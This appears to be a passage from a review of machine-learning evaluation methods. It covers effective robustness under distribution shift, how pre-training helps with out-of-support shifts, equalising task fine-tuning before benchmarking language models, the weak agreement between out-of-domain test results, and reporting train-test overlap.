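| Shifted test set | Using ImageNet only | Using ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

For 13 models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The predictions also became much more accurate. In the comparison of ImageNet with LAION, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R scores, while ImageNet and LAION accuracy together explained 98%.

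The researchers fitted the plane to the same models they were evaluating, which pulls the residuals towards zero. They therefore also tested downloaded CLIP models that they had not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points, so the main result holds. The exception was ImageNet-R, where 7.49 of the original 39.80 points remained.

CLIP may still be better than an ImageNet classifier at recognising drawings, despite these results. LAION contains many drawings, so a test set taken from it probably includes some too. Adjusting for accuracy on that set removes part of CLIP's ability with drawings from the measure. This adjustment makes sense for testing whether CLIP generalises unusually well beyond its training data, but not for choosing which model to use on drawings. Whether to adjust also affects how to read the 30-point excess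 that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found on ImageNet-Sketch after removing the closest matches from LAION, because they predicted CLIP's accuracy from ImageNet alone.

Shi and colleagues list several limits. Evaluators need to know the training distribution of every model, which rules out models with private training data. The in-domain sets must be more similar to one another than to the shifted sets. The study handles only two training datasets at a time, and adding more would mean training more models to fit the prediction. The shifted sets are fixed, and may not be out-of-domain for a model pre-trained on web data. Evaluators could at least identify this last problem before computing residuals by labeling each test set separately for each model.

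### Shifts that pre-training does and doesn't help with

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) measured the effective robustness of 55 pre-trained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, against a baseline of 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, no pre-trained model gained more than 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the same models gained substantially.

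They argue that pre-training helps with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases in that data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has two features, an animal's shape and the darkness of the photograph, and every fine-tuning photograph was taken in daytime and has a darkness of 0. Each fine-tuning step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the weight for darkness keeps its value from pre-training. The weight for shape ends up at the value that best fits the fine-tuning data, wherever it started. Pre-training can therefore affect predictions for night photographs but not for daytime ones.

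Suppose that 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that the test set reverses these proportions. The distributions differ greatly, but the test set contains no new kind of image. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this an in-support shift, and they would call a shift to night photographs an out-of-support shift. They built two shifts of each type by altering ImageNet. Pre-trained models had close to zero effective robustness to the in-support shifts, in which a colour tint stopped matching the class or the class frequencies changed. The same models had substantial effective robustness to the out-of-support shifts, in which the test images had unseen tints or were upside down.

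The researchers also used a classifier to divide natural test sets into images that resembled ImageNet images and images that didn't. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-trained models gained more on the images that didn't. On ImageNet-V2, they gained very little on either group. The researchers suggest that ImageNet-V2 may contain harder photographs, in which case pre-training on more kinds of images wouldn't help much.

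If one evaluator tests a pre-trained model on reversed cats and dogs and another tests it on drawings, both can correctly call their results out-of-distribution, but only the second is likely to find a benefit from pre-training. Some of that benefit may come from drawings in the pre-training data.

### Giving every model the same practice

Models can also differ in how much training they have had on the form of a test. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions has an advantage on a multiple-choice test, even if its training data didn't include the test's questions or cover its subject. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They regard it as legitimate, unlike training on the test items, but argue that it distorts comparisons. They propose fine-tuning every model on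 the same task data before testing.

They tested 56 language models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the exam questions in MMLU and the school mathematics in GSM8K. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy and C is the computation used in pre-training. Models score at the guessing rate r below the threshold c, and their accuracy improves at rate α above c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal computation.

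They then fine-tuned all the models, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. They also tested models on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. In the usual format, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options and picks one.

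| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, usual format | 0.1 | |
| ARC Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, usual format | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The ARC and HellaSwag results are strong evidence that format matters, because the questions were the same in both versions. If the newer models had memorised the answers or knew more, they should have led in both formats. With the reverse change on MMLU, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points when the models no longer had to choose from a list.

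The adjustment also changed the comparison between model families. Qwen 1.5, whose developers included instruction data in pre-training, clearly outscored Llama 2 and Pythia on both benchmarks. After the same fine-tuning, all three scored nearly the same for a given amount of computation.

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older models on the task data and compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads. When both groups were then fine-tuned further, each lead fell to 0.6 points. The method can therefore remove an advantage that came from task training.

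Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format of the test, so it may remove other advantages too. If a newer model had learned more mathematics in pre-training, the older ones could catch up during fine-tuning, and the final scores would not show a real difference. The GSM8K result is therefore weaker evidence about format than the multiple-choice results.

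Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026) gave 61 models equal fine-tuning before testing them on 24 benchmarks. Without the fine-tuning, the models' rankings often differed between benchmarks. With it, the rankings were much more consistent, and they agreed almost perfectly even within a single model family. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the scores after fine-tuning alongside the ordinary ones, which remain useful to people who will use a model as it is.

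The choice of fine-tuning data can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

Their alternative needs only one labelled example, which they use to teach the model the format through reinforcement learning. They then have the model answer each test question several times and reward answers that match its most common one. The model trains on the test questions but never sees their correct answers. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

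Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning led the original model by an average of 27.07 points, but afterwards the lead almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. A version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which suggests that the method doesn't remove every difference. But the original model may have caught up by learning what the other versions had already learned, so equal scores after training don't show that the models reasoned equally well before it. The earlier scores also came from the papers that introduced the models, so some of the change may be due to different test settings.

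### Whether one out-of-domain result predicts another

Suppose model B beats model A on sailing, a subject neither was trained on. Whether B would also beat A on another subject absent from their training data depends on how closely out-of-domain results agree. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this agreement in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

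They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested them on that dataset and seven others. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on SNLI, where guessing gives 50%:

| Test set | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo2 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
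| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

An evaluator who used only SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises much better, while one who used only PAWS would conclude the opposite.

Boglioni and colleagues also looked for agreement within each model. They tested it at many points during fine-tuning and predicted its score on each out-of-domain set from its in-domain score at the same point. The residuals show when the model did better or worse on a set than expected, much as effective robustness does. They then computed the correlation between the residuals for each pair of test sets:

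partial correlation = corr(e₁, e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the lists of residuals for the two sets. Without this adjustment, most sets would appear to agree just because all the scores tend to rise during training.

The researchers found no general pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show stronger agreement. Some of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT stayed near the guessing rate of 50% on PAWS and WNLI, and small random changes around that rate can correlate positively or negatively with scores on any other test set. The study also covers only one task, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the models had encountered the test sets in pre-training. The study is still good evidence against relying on a single out-of-domain test set.

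GMD gives similar results for molecules. The table compares MACE, trained only on each task, with MACE-MP-0 Large, pre-trained and then fine-tuned on the same task. The values are average force errors in meV per ångström.

| Task | In-domain: MACE | In-domain: MACE-MP-0 Large | Out-of-domain: MACE | Out-of-domain: MACE-MP-0 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Chain Extension | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
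| Fragment Combination | 5.3 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Fragment Fusion | 4.7 | 9.8 | 88.9 | 64.8 |
| Fragment Duplication | 4.9 | 8.4 | 39.0 | 32.0 |
| Fragment Fission | 4.9 | 8.4 | 188.6 | 74.8 |

MACE has the lower in-domain error on every task, but MACE-MP-0 Large does better on the withheld molecules in three of the five. Two of those three reversals, on Duplication and Fission, aren't independent, because both tasks use the same trained models. The models are trained on molecules with one acid group, then tested on molecules with two in Duplication and on alcohols and aldehydes, which each contain part of the group, in Fission. Nourollah and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the fairly small difference on Duplication is less certain than the one on Fission.

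For other models, performance on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another. In Chain Extension, models train on chains of two to six carbon atoms and predict forces in chains of seven to thirteen. DimeNet++'s error rose about 470-fold on the longer chains but only 29% in Combination. NequIP's error rose 84% on the longer chains but about 240-fold in Fission.

Nourollah and colleagues then tried to make two of the tasks easier. When the training data included long chains with a different chemical group attached, nearly every model handled the withheld lengths well. For Fusion, they added amides, which combine two simpler groups similarly to carboxylic acids, but errors on the acids stayed high. Good results on longer chains are therefore not evidence that a model can handle new combinations of chemical groups.

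### What to report beside each score

Developers often publish no information about the overlap between training and test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined 30 language models in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) and found such information for only nine. For four of these, the developers had released the training data under open licences. For the other five, they had published overlap statistics and explained how they computed them. The paper argues that developers should do one or the other whenever they report results on a public test set.

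These statistics cover only direct leakage, so a low figure doesn't tell readers whether the test was in-domain. A fuller report on model A's sailing score might contain these entries:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Score and uncertainty | 52% of 400 questions, with a standard error of 2.5 points |
| Label and rule | Out-of-domain, because fewer than 10% of the questions have a closely related training document |
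| Reference data | The pre-training corpus and the fine-tuning set |
| Evidence for the label | A search of both found related documents for 4% of the questions |
| Direct leakage | No exact copies found, and no search for paraphrases |
| Practice with the task | The fine-tuning set includes 20,000 multiple-choice questions on other subjects |
| In-domain comparison | 90% on geography and 78% on biology |
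| Other out-of-domain results | None, since sailing was the only out-of-domain subject tested |

According to the last entry, readers should not treat the sailing score as a measure of how model A handles unfamiliar subjects in general. If the developer had kept the corpus private, the label, its evidence and the entry for direct leakage would have to be "unknown".
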